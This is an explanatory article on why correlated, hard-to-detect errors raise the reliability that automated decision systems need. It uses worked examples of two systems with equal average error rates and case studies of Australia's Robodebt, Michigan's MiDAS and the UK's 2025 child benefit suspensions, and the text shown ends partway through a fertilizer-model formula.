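# How error correlation and detectability change the required reliability of automated work

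## What an average error rate leaves out

In engineering, reliability is a system's ability to do its intended job over a stated period and under stated conditions. For work that consists of many separate decisions, such as rulings on benefit claims or loan applications, the usual measure is the average error rate (p), the share of all decisions over a long period that are wrong. An organisation considering automating such work often compares the average for its staff with the average for the software and treats the lower as safer. This is a fair way to compare the number of mistakes over many years, but it does not show how the mistakes are distributed within those years. The distribution matters because an office that can correct four wrong decisions a day may be unable to correct 400.

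*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly distinguishes capability from reliability for AI in general. Average accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) measures a system's capability. A claim about reliability also needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence that still holds for the version now in use.

### Nines and independence

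Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A system that is right 99% of the time has two nines, 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four, so each extra nine cuts errors to a tenth. An office that decides 1,000,000 claims a year, or 4,000 on each of 250 working days, would get an average of 10,000 wrong each year with two nines, 1,000 with three and 100 with four. The office in this example has three nines, or an average error rate of 0.1%.

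An error rate depends heavily on what counts as a decision and what counts as an error. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an older essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the US figure of about one traffic death per 100 million miles, assumes 100 decisions per mile, and arrives at one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. It mainly argues that machine-learning benchmarks reward good average performance while driving requires good worst-case performance, and that each additional nine of reliability typically takes another unit of engineering effort. Commenters objected that a driver can correct most bad decisions with the next one, and that road and vehicle engineers deserve some of the credit. Both objections seem right, and they make the one-in-10-billion figure hard to interpret. The claims office is simpler because each claim is one decision, which is wrong if the claimant should have had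 a different answer.

Two errors are independent when learning that one decision is wrong does not change the probability that the other is wrong. If each decision has probability p of being wrong, the probability that both are wrong is then p × p, which is one in a million when p is 0.1%. Independence is a strong assumption, but it is convenient because it makes large totals very predictable. For n independent decisions a year, the number of errors has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of √(np(1 − p)), which is about 32 when n = 1,000,000 and p = 0.001.

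### Two systems with the same average

Suppose the office can choose between two systems. System A has a 0.1% chance of deciding each claim wrongly, independently of the other claims. System B makes no errors in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year it gets a random 10% of claims wrong, which is 100,000 errors. Both systems average 1,000 errors a year.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
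| Average errors per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors in an ordinary year | about 940 to 1,060 | 0 |
| Errors in the bad year | no distinct bad year | about 100,000 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly total | about 32 | about 9,950 |
| Chance that a claim is wrong, if another claim from the same year is wrong | 0.1% | 10% |

System A will exceed 1,100 errors in roughly one year in a thousand. An office can plan for that with a fixed appeals team and a fixed compensation budget. With system B, the same team would sit idle for decades and then face about 400 wrong decisions every working day. Some people would still prefer B, and they would have no reason to avoid it if each error did the same harm regardless of how many others occurred with it. The case against B depends on harm growing faster than the number of errors, for instance because the appeals process collapses or because claimants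 go months without income while they wait.

B also looks better than A on almost any record an office is likely to have. B has about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of going ten years in a row without an error. An auditor who relied on ten error-free years would estimate B's error rate at zero.

The last row of the table is the core of the difference. Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than chance would produce. The error correlation (φ) puts a number on this: it is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables that record whether each of two decisions is wrong. In symbols,

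φ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation φ is zero for system A. For system B, two claims from the same year are both wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, and φ is about 0.1. Most fields would consider that a weak correlation, but here it multiplies the spread of the yearly total by more than 300. Real systems fall somewhere between A and B. The one-factor model describes them by making each case depend partly on a random influence common to all cases and partly on one of its own. Pan and colleagues list the excess variation, which statisticians call overdispersion, among the difficulties of working with field records of AI failures.

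Statisticians would call system B's yearly total fat-tailed. The term has several definitions, and here it means that extreme totals are far more likely than under a normal distribution with the same average and spread. System B has a one in 100 chance of making 100,000 errors or more in a year. A normal distribution with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 9,950 would put that chance at about one in 10²³. B's total is fat-tailed even though it has, in effect, only two possible values, so a fat tail in this sense doesn't require a power law, which many readers will associate with the term. Under a power law, the probability of exceeding some size falls off as a fixed power of that size and never reaches zero. Wealth and earthquakes are common examples. The claims office's total cannot follow a power law all the way up, because the office cannot get more than 1,000,000 claims wrong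 in a year.

### One model in place of many clerks

System B's pattern can arise without a computer, but copying one model across every case makes it much easier to produce. Suppose the office employs 100 clerks, who each decide 10,000 claims a year. One clerk misunderstands a rule that bears on a tenth of all claims, and so gets 1,000 wrong. If one model with the same misunderstanding replaced all 100 clerks, it would get 100,000 wrong. The misunderstanding would then be a shared fault, meaning one defect in a model, rule, data source or update that makes many decisions wrong. Its fault share (f), the share of decisions it makes wrong while it is active, would be 10%.

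The other 99 clerks make mistakes too, but partly for their own reasons. One is new, another is tired, and a third always confuses the same two forms. The human office would reach 100,000 errors this way only if every clerk misread the same rule in the same year. Errors can also spread faster with a model, because a new version can start deciding every claim on the same morning, while a bad habit has to pass from one clerk to another.

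*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares human raters of recorded speech with an automated judge. On speech clarity, one human rater's average score was 3.74 and another's was 4.85. Human raters get tired, have moods and gradually change how they read the instructions. An automated judge should be steadier because it has none of these problems, though the paper calls this stability, not accuracy. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, also reports far more disagreement among people than among AI models, even across different model families and prompts. Differences between clerks make an office's decisions less fair, but they also keep the clerks from all being wrong at once, which matters if the office is worried about bad years.

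The human office does not match system A either, because clerks also share causes of error. They attend the same training course, work from the same manual, receive the same misprinted form and get tired at the same time of day. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a well-known and disputed finding from 2011 that the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily through a session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. People's individual errors are not purely random either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that when participants were asked again about questions they had answered wrongly, their errors were broadly consistent, though more so for some kinds of question than others. If many clerks share such a weakness, a wave of claims that triggers it will produce correlated errors. Clerks and copies therefore differ in degree, but the difference can still be very large, because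 clerks share only some of what copies have entirely in common.

### Errors that are scattered and still repeat

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI errors differ from human ones more in their weirdness than in their frequency or severity. Human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and writing on the limb before surgery. Errors from large language models, by contrast, come "without any clustering around particular topics". A model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and its wrong answers come with as much confidence as its correct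 ones.

AI errors can be correlated even if they do not cluster by topic. Clustering by topic is about where errors lie among all the questions someone might ask. Correlation, for the claims office, is about how many of this year's claims turn out wrong together. Suppose the software reverses day and month when it reads the dates on one employer's payslips. The error is isolated by topic because the software reads other payslips and other dates correctly, so testing neighbouring cases would not reveal it. But it can recur on every claim that comes with a payslip from that employer.

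A recurring fault can cause a bad year when the number of claims that trigger it jumps. If the payslip comes with a steady 0.1% of claims, the office gets about 1,000 errors a year and looks just like system A. But a payroll company might adopt the same layout for a tenth of all claimants, or an update might introduce the date error for a layout that is already common. Either event would lead to 100,000 wrong decisions, even if the model's errors were as weird as before.

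Later work also suggests that Schneier and Sanders overstated how scattered errors are, at least for some models. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, wrote a program that learns simple rules for catching a given model's invalid outputs. For the smallest model they tried, three rules caught 75% of its faulty TypeScript programs. For another model on the same task, the whole set of rules caught only 4%. All five models were small. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, compared mistakes in 224 students' solutions to school mathematics problems with mistakes in 224 AI-written ones. They converted each faulty passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distances between them. The average distance between neighbouring errors was 0.114 for the AI solutions and 0.176 for the students'. The test covered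 only 14 problems, and all the AI solutions came from one instruction to write like a student, which may have made their errors more alike.

The claim about confidence is also somewhat dated. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that recent ones state their confidence more accurately than earlier ones, but had not become better on every test at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones.

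An average error rate doesn't show how often the same input produces the same error again. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn with some randomness, all carry the same meaning. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked 16 widely used models 175 clear questions, 20 times each. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The study measured agreement, not correctness, and used questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, so these figures don't estimate how often errors repeat in an office. They do make it unlikely that a model's answer to a plain question varies randomly each time it is asked.

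On longer tasks, however, Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency across all the models they tested. They ran each task five times, with the models' adjustable randomness set to zero where possible, and scored consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. Within one family of models, the larger ones erred more consistently on easy questions and more erratically on hard ones, though the result for hard questions was less clear. Graham and colleagues dispute the measure and report that most conventional measures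 of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data.

For routine claims, errors that repeat when a claim is rerun probably matter most. But the office could have a bad year even if errors varied randomly between runs. Suppose that in system B's bad year each claim had a separate 10% chance of going wrong, so a second run of the same claim would usually come out right. The office would still get about 100,000 claims wrong, because the higher error probability applies to every claim.

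### Correlation across cases and correlation across systems

The discussion so far has concerned correlation across the cases that one system decides. Much of the literature on AI and correlated failure is about correlation across different systems that decide the same case. A grid can show the difference, with a row for each claim, a column for each decision system, and a mark for every wrong decision. Correlation across cases appears as a column that has almost no marks in most years and is full of them in one, while correlation across systems appears as rows with marks in several columns.

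*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) is the standard treatment of the problem across systems. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own human evaluator, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better to choose the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people on average if both kept their human evaluators. This loss occurs even without a sudden breakdown, because there is no second, independent opinion on the candidates who remain after the first firm has hired.

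An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors fall repeatedly on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) studies "outcome homogenization", the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they face. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably produced more outcome homogenization. Systems that shared an underlying model had mixed results, depending on how developers had adapted the model to each task.

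Either correlation can occur without the other. Two unrelated systems might each have a bad year once a century, in different years and for different reasons. Each would be as dangerous as system B, but the other could catch its errors. Two other systems might both fail on the same 1,000 unusual claims every year. Their yearly totals would be as steady as system A's, but a second opinion would not help those claimants. The value of a second opinion depends on joint error, meaning how often both systems are wrong on the same case. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) distinguishes joint error from agreement, because two accurate systems agree most of the time by both being right.

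An office that buys a second system to guard against a bad year assumes that the first system's errors can cluster and that the second system's errors will not coincide with them. The second assumption is often doubtful. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model have such strongly correlated failures that multiplying their error rates gives the wrong probability that they will fail together. Different models can also make the same mistake. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), ten of twelve prompts about nonexistent software packages each fooled at least 16 of 17 models.

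## How single faults became mass errors in public decisions

Real public agencies have had years like system B's bad year. Agencies in Michigan (from 2013), Australia (from 2015) and the United Kingdom (in 2025) each applied one faulty rule or data source to tens or hundreds of thousands of people before stopping.

None of the three is known to have used machine learning. The Royal Commission on the Australian scheme described its automation as "a system of business rules" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). In a reply to state auditors, Michigan's unemployment agency also described a programmed rule, under which its system allowed a stop on payments when the agency received conflicting information about a material fact (Michigan UIA, 2023). The British tax authority matched one list against another and left the rest to staff. The cases are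 therefore evidence about automation at scale, and they apply to a machine-learning model to the extent that an office uses one version of it to decide everybody's case.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compiled by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, describes how it worked. The tax office gave the department the income that employers had reported for each recipient over a financial year. Software compared this with what the recipient had declared. If the two differed, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or accepted the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights under review. Whenever the fortnightly average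 exceeded what a recipient could earn before the benefit fell, the department assumed it had overpaid and raised a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops working and claims benefit for the next 13, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over the year as A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software finds 13 overpayments when there were none. The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by an expert who prepared a report for the commission, points out that many benefit recipients do not have steady earnings. Students are especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

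The department started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and later added five more years. According to *Accountability and justice*, the report of a Senate inquiry, the department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

The share of wrong decisions depends on what counts as wrong. Averaging alone could not legally prove a debt, and in 2020, according to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. By the legal standard, all of these debts were wrong, though some of the amounts may have been about right. The best available figure for accuracy comes from the department's own pilot, which the commission called "alarming". The pilot results implied that, at full scale,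 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

People inside the department therefore had evidence of the fault before the full launch. Frontline staff noticed it too, and in January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts and that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence a person had already supplied. In less than 15 minutes, the minister dictated a response that did not address the incorrect debts. According to the commission, senior managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and briefings to the minister in 2016 left out the staff's concerns.

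The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, yet it continued until November 2019. Outside complaints failed to stop it for at least two reasons. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, two departments misled the investigators, and one of them withheld legal advice it had held since 2014. Appeals also reached the tribunal one at a time, so a ruling against averaging cancelled one debt and the next person had to win the same argument again. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-tier decisions went against averaging while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal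 cases with significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions.

Estimates of Robodebt's cost vary with what they include. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) put it at A$565 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives more than A$2.4 billion. The larger figure is close to the sum of the A$1.751 billion in debts that the government wrote off, the first class-action settlement of A$112 million and the second of A$548.5 million. If it was calculated that way, most of it is money the government was never entitled to collect.

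The first settlement dates from 2021. Lawyers for the claimants appealed it in September 2024 because it did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A Federal Court judge approved the second settlement in June 2026. It gives about 125,000 people a total of A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The payments were due before the end of 2026, and the government announced legislation to exempt them from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

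### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the US$47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to issue findings of unemployment benefit fraud. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that agency records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. It ran for nearly two years without active human oversight.

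MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and the state found that 93% of those it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93% figure covers findings made by the computer system (Associated Press, 2017). Early reports counted at least 20,000 wrongly accused people, while the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number at about 40,000. That is 75% as many as the flagged cases, though one person could have more than one case. An estimate that 75% to 93% of the flagged cases were wrong seems reasonable.

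The appeals record supports this. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. This would be weak evidence on its own, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal.

Claimants and their lawyers were among the first to recognise the pattern. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. Meanwhile, state officials were praising the system for saving money and rooting out fraud. A jump in fraud findings could look like success, and it also brought in revenue. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, fraud claims spiked as soon as the system started, and a state fund made up mostly of fraud fines grew from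 $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million.

The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal before the deadline. Those who did appeal faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In autumn 2015 the agency promised that employees would double-check the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

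The claimants who sued waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement, which refunds them more than the agency had falsely said they owed.

### The UK child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the United Kingdom's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. It wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the attempt in unusual detail, from pilot to relaunch.

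The Home Office compared the list of claimants with airline passenger data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The data had known gaps. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a real one. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The matching also missed the return of anyone who flew out and came back by ferry, by the Channel Tunnel or across the land border from Ireland.

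HMRC knew that it could not rely on travel data alone. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show the tax that employers deduct from wages, and took no action if they found signs that a claimant still worked in the UK. This check cleared 527 of the 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 families and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

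Three things had changed when the rollout began in August 2025. The experienced staff were not yet available, and HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for temporary workers, so it moved the check to the end of the process. People who had travelled within the European Economic Area, probably a majority, now received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data covered five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and discovered it only after the rollout started, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. Some of the cases that followed were claims for children born after the supposed absence.

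HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families. By April 2026 it had confirmed 8,829 as eligible and cleared another 5,327 through payroll checks, so 14,156 of the suspensions (59%) were wrong. It had found 38% of the families ineligible, and the remaining cases were still open. The 59% is approximate. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have confirmed some who were ineligible. It also stopped payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been entitled to the money.

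Families noticed the errors before HMRC did. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that parents in England joined hundreds already affected in Northern Ireland. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that HMRC announced a review after MPs on the Treasury Select Committee demanded answers, and describes a mother who lost her payments after five days in New York. HMRC had no direct measure of claimants' experience. Total complaints about Child Benefit did not increase, but telephone calls did, and HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act.

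HMRC's weekly figures show how much a short delay can matter. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks of the rollout. If the overall error share applied to them, about 1,200 eligible families had lost payments before HMRC increased the pace in mid-September. A review of the first replies might have caught the problem then. Instead, weekly openings rose to 5,240 by late October. From the week it recognised the problem until it stopped, HMRC opened about 10,600 enquiries, 44% of the total. At the same error share, about 6,000 of the wrong suspensions date from those weeks. A later section gives a formula for how errors build up before and after an alarm, based on volume, fault share and time.

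HMRC then acted fairly quickly and brought back a simpler payroll check. By mid-November it had completed 76% of the cases it found eligible, and by the end of December 93%. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about one in 280 of those wrongly suspended. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be paid, so the total is a poor measure of the harm. HMRC had not yet calculated the cost of the repair, including answering more than 22,500 calls. It still estimated gross savings of £60 million from the rollout, compared with a planned £128 million for the year.

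### The cases side by side

| | Fault share | Volume | Time until stopped | Cost of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 60% probably inaccurate, from the pilot; all averaged debts without legal basis | About 433,000 people with illegitimate debts | About four years, to November 2019 | More than A$2.4 billion, apparently including written-off debts |
| MiDAS | Roughly 75% to 93% of fraud findings | 53,633 fraud findings; about 40,000 people wrongly accused | 22 months, to August 2015 | $20 million settlement |
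| UK child benefit | 59% of suspensions | 23,794 suspensions; 14,156 wrong | About three months, to the end of October 2025 | £3,200 in compensation by April 2026; HMRC had not yet costed the repair |

The costs are hard to compare because they include different things. The faults that ran longer cost much more to correct, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of duration from the effects of size and severity.

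The fault shares are much higher than the 10% in the claims office example because they count only decisions against claimants. The wrong suspensions in the UK affected 0.2% of all 6.9 million families who receive Child Benefit. Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that its enquiries would involve fewer than 1% of eligible recipients, and described the effect on them as a "small additional administrational burden". The percentage was correct, but HMRC underestimated the burden, since these families lost their payments first and then had to prove their case to an office that could not keep up with its calls.

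An organisation setting a target therefore needs an error rate for each type of decision that can do serious harm, as well as one for its work as a whole. If a system flags few people for fraud, its overall error rate can be very low even when most of those accusations are wrong.

### The same errors spread at random

If HMRC's 14,156 wrong suspensions had been spread randomly over a year, there would have been about 270 a week, and rarely fewer than 240 or more than 305. A permanent team could have handled that. In the actual rollout, the weekly number rose from an estimated 130 in the first week to about 3,100 in the worst week.

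Spreading the errors over time would have helped much less in Australia. Robodebt's 433,000 people over about four years average roughly 400 per working day, the same daily load as in system B's bad year, but for four years instead of one. Random errors would, however, have affected different people, and seldom the same person twice, whereas someone with irregular earnings could receive a wrong debt for every year under review. If one person in ten received a wrong debt each year at random, only one in 1,000 would receive one three years running, compared with one in ten if the same people triggered the fault every year.

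Even if spread evenly over time, Michigan's 40,000 false accusations would have averaged about 1,800 a month. But errors scattered across all of an unemployment agency's work would mostly have been of other kinds, such as late payments or wrong amounts, and some would have favoured the claimant. The errors MiDAS made in its fraud findings were all false accusations of fraud, a serious charge.

Random errors would have been worse in one respect, because they are harder to find and repair. With 75% of MiDAS fraud findings wrong, an auditor who picked ten at random would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of finding all ten correct. If errors had been scattered randomly among 0.2% of Child Benefit families, an auditor who picked ten families would have had a 98% chance of finding no errors. Northern Irish families could recognise a common problem because they shared a route home. The shared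 errors were also simpler to repair than random ones, which would each have needed a separate investigation. HMRC reinstated 5,327 payments with one type of check, and the Australian government cancelled all the averaged debts with one decision.

This makes it harder to excuse how long Robodebt and MiDAS ran. Each agency could have found its fault by checking a few files, without sophisticated statistics, and an official with the authority to stop the system could then have done so.

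### Whether automation was the cause

The UK case is the clearest evidence that this kind of failure can happen without automated decisions. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end eligibility. Staff took each of these steps, following guidance. But they no longer had the payroll check available when they suspended a payment, so their involvement did little to catch this fault.

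Much of the harm came from HMRC's decision to suspend payments before asking families about their claims, which it made before it dropped the payroll check. The check, which HMRC later restored, cleared 5,327 families, or 38% of the wrong suspensions. If staff had carried it out at the start, HMRC would still have suspended 18,467 families, of whom at least 8,829, or 48%, were eligible. Even in the pilot, with experienced staff and the full check, 39% of the families who lost their payments were eligible. HMRC regarded the pilot as a success because 61% of its enquiries found an ineligible claim, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit work.

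The National Audit Office blames weaknesses in governance and risk management. No single senior official was responsible for the project. Staff at a workshop in May 2025 agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the letter, and nobody formally assessed the risks.

In Australia, automation contributed more. Before Robodebt, the department used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real income. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files for each financial year and could demand information from employers. Robodebt began with 866,857 discrepancies from three years, more than 14 times as many per year. Clerks applying the same averaging rule would have raised equally unlawful debts, but at the old pace they could have reviewed only about 80,000 files in four years.

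That comparison may blame the software too much, because the expansion was itself a policy. The forecast savings depended on removing staff from the process. The department required recipients to disprove debts, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for averaging their income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and a costly failure of public administration. It criticised officials for neglecting the law, rushing the scheme, pursuing savings for ministers and hiding the legal problem. The commission proposed a legal framework with a clear route to review, publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It did not recommend that the government give up automation.

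The causes in Michigan are harder to separate. The faulty data import was a technical failure, and human adjudicators reading the same incomplete records might have made some of the same mistakes. But they could also have noticed that a record was incomplete, or become suspicious when nearly every file looked like fraud. The state removed that safeguard when it let the system issue findings without review. The auditor found problems with the agency's conduct as well as its software, particularly its failure to tell people properly what they were accused of and how to respond.

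Automation accounts for much of the scale in Australia and Michigan, while choices about evidence, staffing and the burden of proof account for much of the harm in all three cases. HMRC's relaunch in March 2026 addressed both scale and harm. Claimants now have at least a month to respond before they lose any money, and HMRC again does the payroll check first. It also capped new enquiries at 50 a week, rising to 100 in late April, with a separate team checking every case. At 50 a week, even a fault as bad as the one in 2025 would lead HMRC to open enquiries into about 390 eligible families in three months.

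## Choosing the harm to limit

HMRC's cap of 50 enquiries a week limits how many families any fault can affect, but it also means HMRC finds fewer ineligible claims each week. Whether an office should accept such a trade-off depends on how harm grows with the number of errors, and in one simple case preventing bad years achieves nothing.

### When correlation makes no difference

Suppose every wrong decision does the same harm, h, and the harms add up. The expected harm in a year is then h times the average number of wrong decisions, whether or not the errors are independent. Systems A and B both average 1,000 errors a year, so each has an expected harm of 1,000h a year, even though B makes 100,000 errors in one year out of 100 and none in the others. A risk-neutral decision-maker cares only about expected harm, and so should pay nothing to replace B with A.

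An individual claimant has no reason to prefer A either, because a claim has a 0.1% chance of going wrong under both A and B. Under B, this is the 1% chance of the claim falling in the bad year multiplied by the 10% chance of it going wrong in that year.

Economists have a well-known argument that governments should be neutral about risk. In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that, under certain conditions, the social cost of a public project's risk approaches zero as the population grows, so that only the expected benefit matters. Foldes and Rees set out the conditions in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977). The government must take all the project's gains, pay all its losses and pass the net gain or loss on through taxes. That net amount must be independent of people's other income, and each person's share of it must become very small. If it cost $1,000 to make good each error,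 system B's bad year would cost 30 million taxpayers about $3 each.

Foldes and Rees doubt that these conditions often hold, because some costs fall unavoidably on small groups and the returns on many projects rise and fall with national income. Both objections apply to a claims office. Wronged claimants bear the loss until someone repays them, and a recession brings more claims just as tax revenue falls. BITRE, an Australian government research bureau, recommends an explicit adjustment for risk when a project greatly affects the welfare of a few people. But this concentration of losses does not favour System A over System B, because both wrong the same number of claimants on average and would need the same adjustment.

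A decision-maker could also dislike large disasters. Thoma (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, defends the view that rationality permits more than one attitude to risk. On that view, avoiding B would be reasonable but not required. The public may not share the dislike. Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of how people respond to various social risks. They looked for a preference for less spread-out losses with the same average, which is the preference for A over B, and found more evidence against it than for it. An office that wants to justify the cost of avoiding B therefore needs a better reason than public fear of disasters.

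### When harm grows faster than the number of errors

System B is worse than system A if an extra error does more harm in a bad year than in an ordinary one. In a claims office, the most likely reason is that staff can correct only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose the appeals team can correct 8 wrong decisions per working day, or 2,000 a year. System A produces about 4 a day, so the team keeps up. In system B's bad year, 400 arrive each day, and 98,000 are still waiting at the end of the year, enough to occupy the team for another 49 years. In practice the office would hire more people or reverse decisions in bulk, but Michigan's backlog of 26,000 appeals suggests that help can come slowly. If harm depends on how long people wait, it grows roughly with the square of the queue's length, because doubling the queue doubles both the number of people waiting and their average wait.

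To see how much this can matter, suppose each of the first 2,000 errors in a year does 1 unit of harm, and each error after that does 10.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in an ordinary year | about 1,000 units | 0 |
| Cost in the bad year | no distinct bad year | 2,000 × 1 + 98,000 × 10 = 982,000 units |
| Expected cost per year | 1,000 units | 0.01 × 982,000 = 9,820 units |

System A has practically no chance of reaching 2,000 errors, so the higher harm value practically never applies to it. B does almost ten times as much expected harm as A with the same average error rate, even for a decision-maker who is neutral about risk. To bring B's expected harm down to A's, the office would have to reduce the frequency of the bad year from once in 100 years to once in 982. B's average error rate would then be about 0.01%, so with these harm values B needs 99.99% reliability to be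 as safe as A is at 99.9%.

The cost of 10 units is an assumption, and a different figure could reverse the result. Shared errors can be cheaper to repair than scattered ones, as HMRC's payroll check showed. If each error beyond 2,000 cost only half a unit, B's expected cost would be 510 units and B would be the better choice. An office therefore has to estimate what a large batch of errors would cost it and its claimants.

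Some losses are too large for an institution to survive, which is why banks hold capital and insurers limit what they cover. Suppose a private contractor runs the claims system, owes 1 unit for every error and has reserves of 10,000 units. With system A, it pays about 1,000 units a year and can budget for them. With B, it goes bankrupt in the first bad year and leaves 90,000 units unpaid, a loss that claimants or the state would bear. The contractor may still prefer B, because its own expected loss with B is only 100 units a year (1% of 10,000), a tenth of its loss with A.

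Irreversibility alone makes A and B worse by the same factor, so it favours neither. A family that loses its home through a wrong decision suffers the same loss whether or not 1,000 other families lose theirs. Irreversible harm does favour A when delay makes the harm permanent. For example, a tenant might manage for a month without benefits but not for six. An office with 4 errors a day could correct nearly all of them in time, while most people in B's bad year would wait too long.

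In other cases the harm comes from a total to which everyone contributes. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, models farms that follow a computer's advice on how much fertilizer to use. Each recommendation has an error with two parts, one common to every farm that uses the same model and one specific to the farm. Besides the loss on each farm, Belgaid adds a cost for the wider effects, proportional to the square of the average error across all farms. One farm's excess can cancel another's shortfall in this average, but an error that all the farms share cannot cancel. If n farms use one model whose squared error averages r, and a share s of that comes from the common part, the expected square of the average error is

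r × (s + (1 − s)/n).

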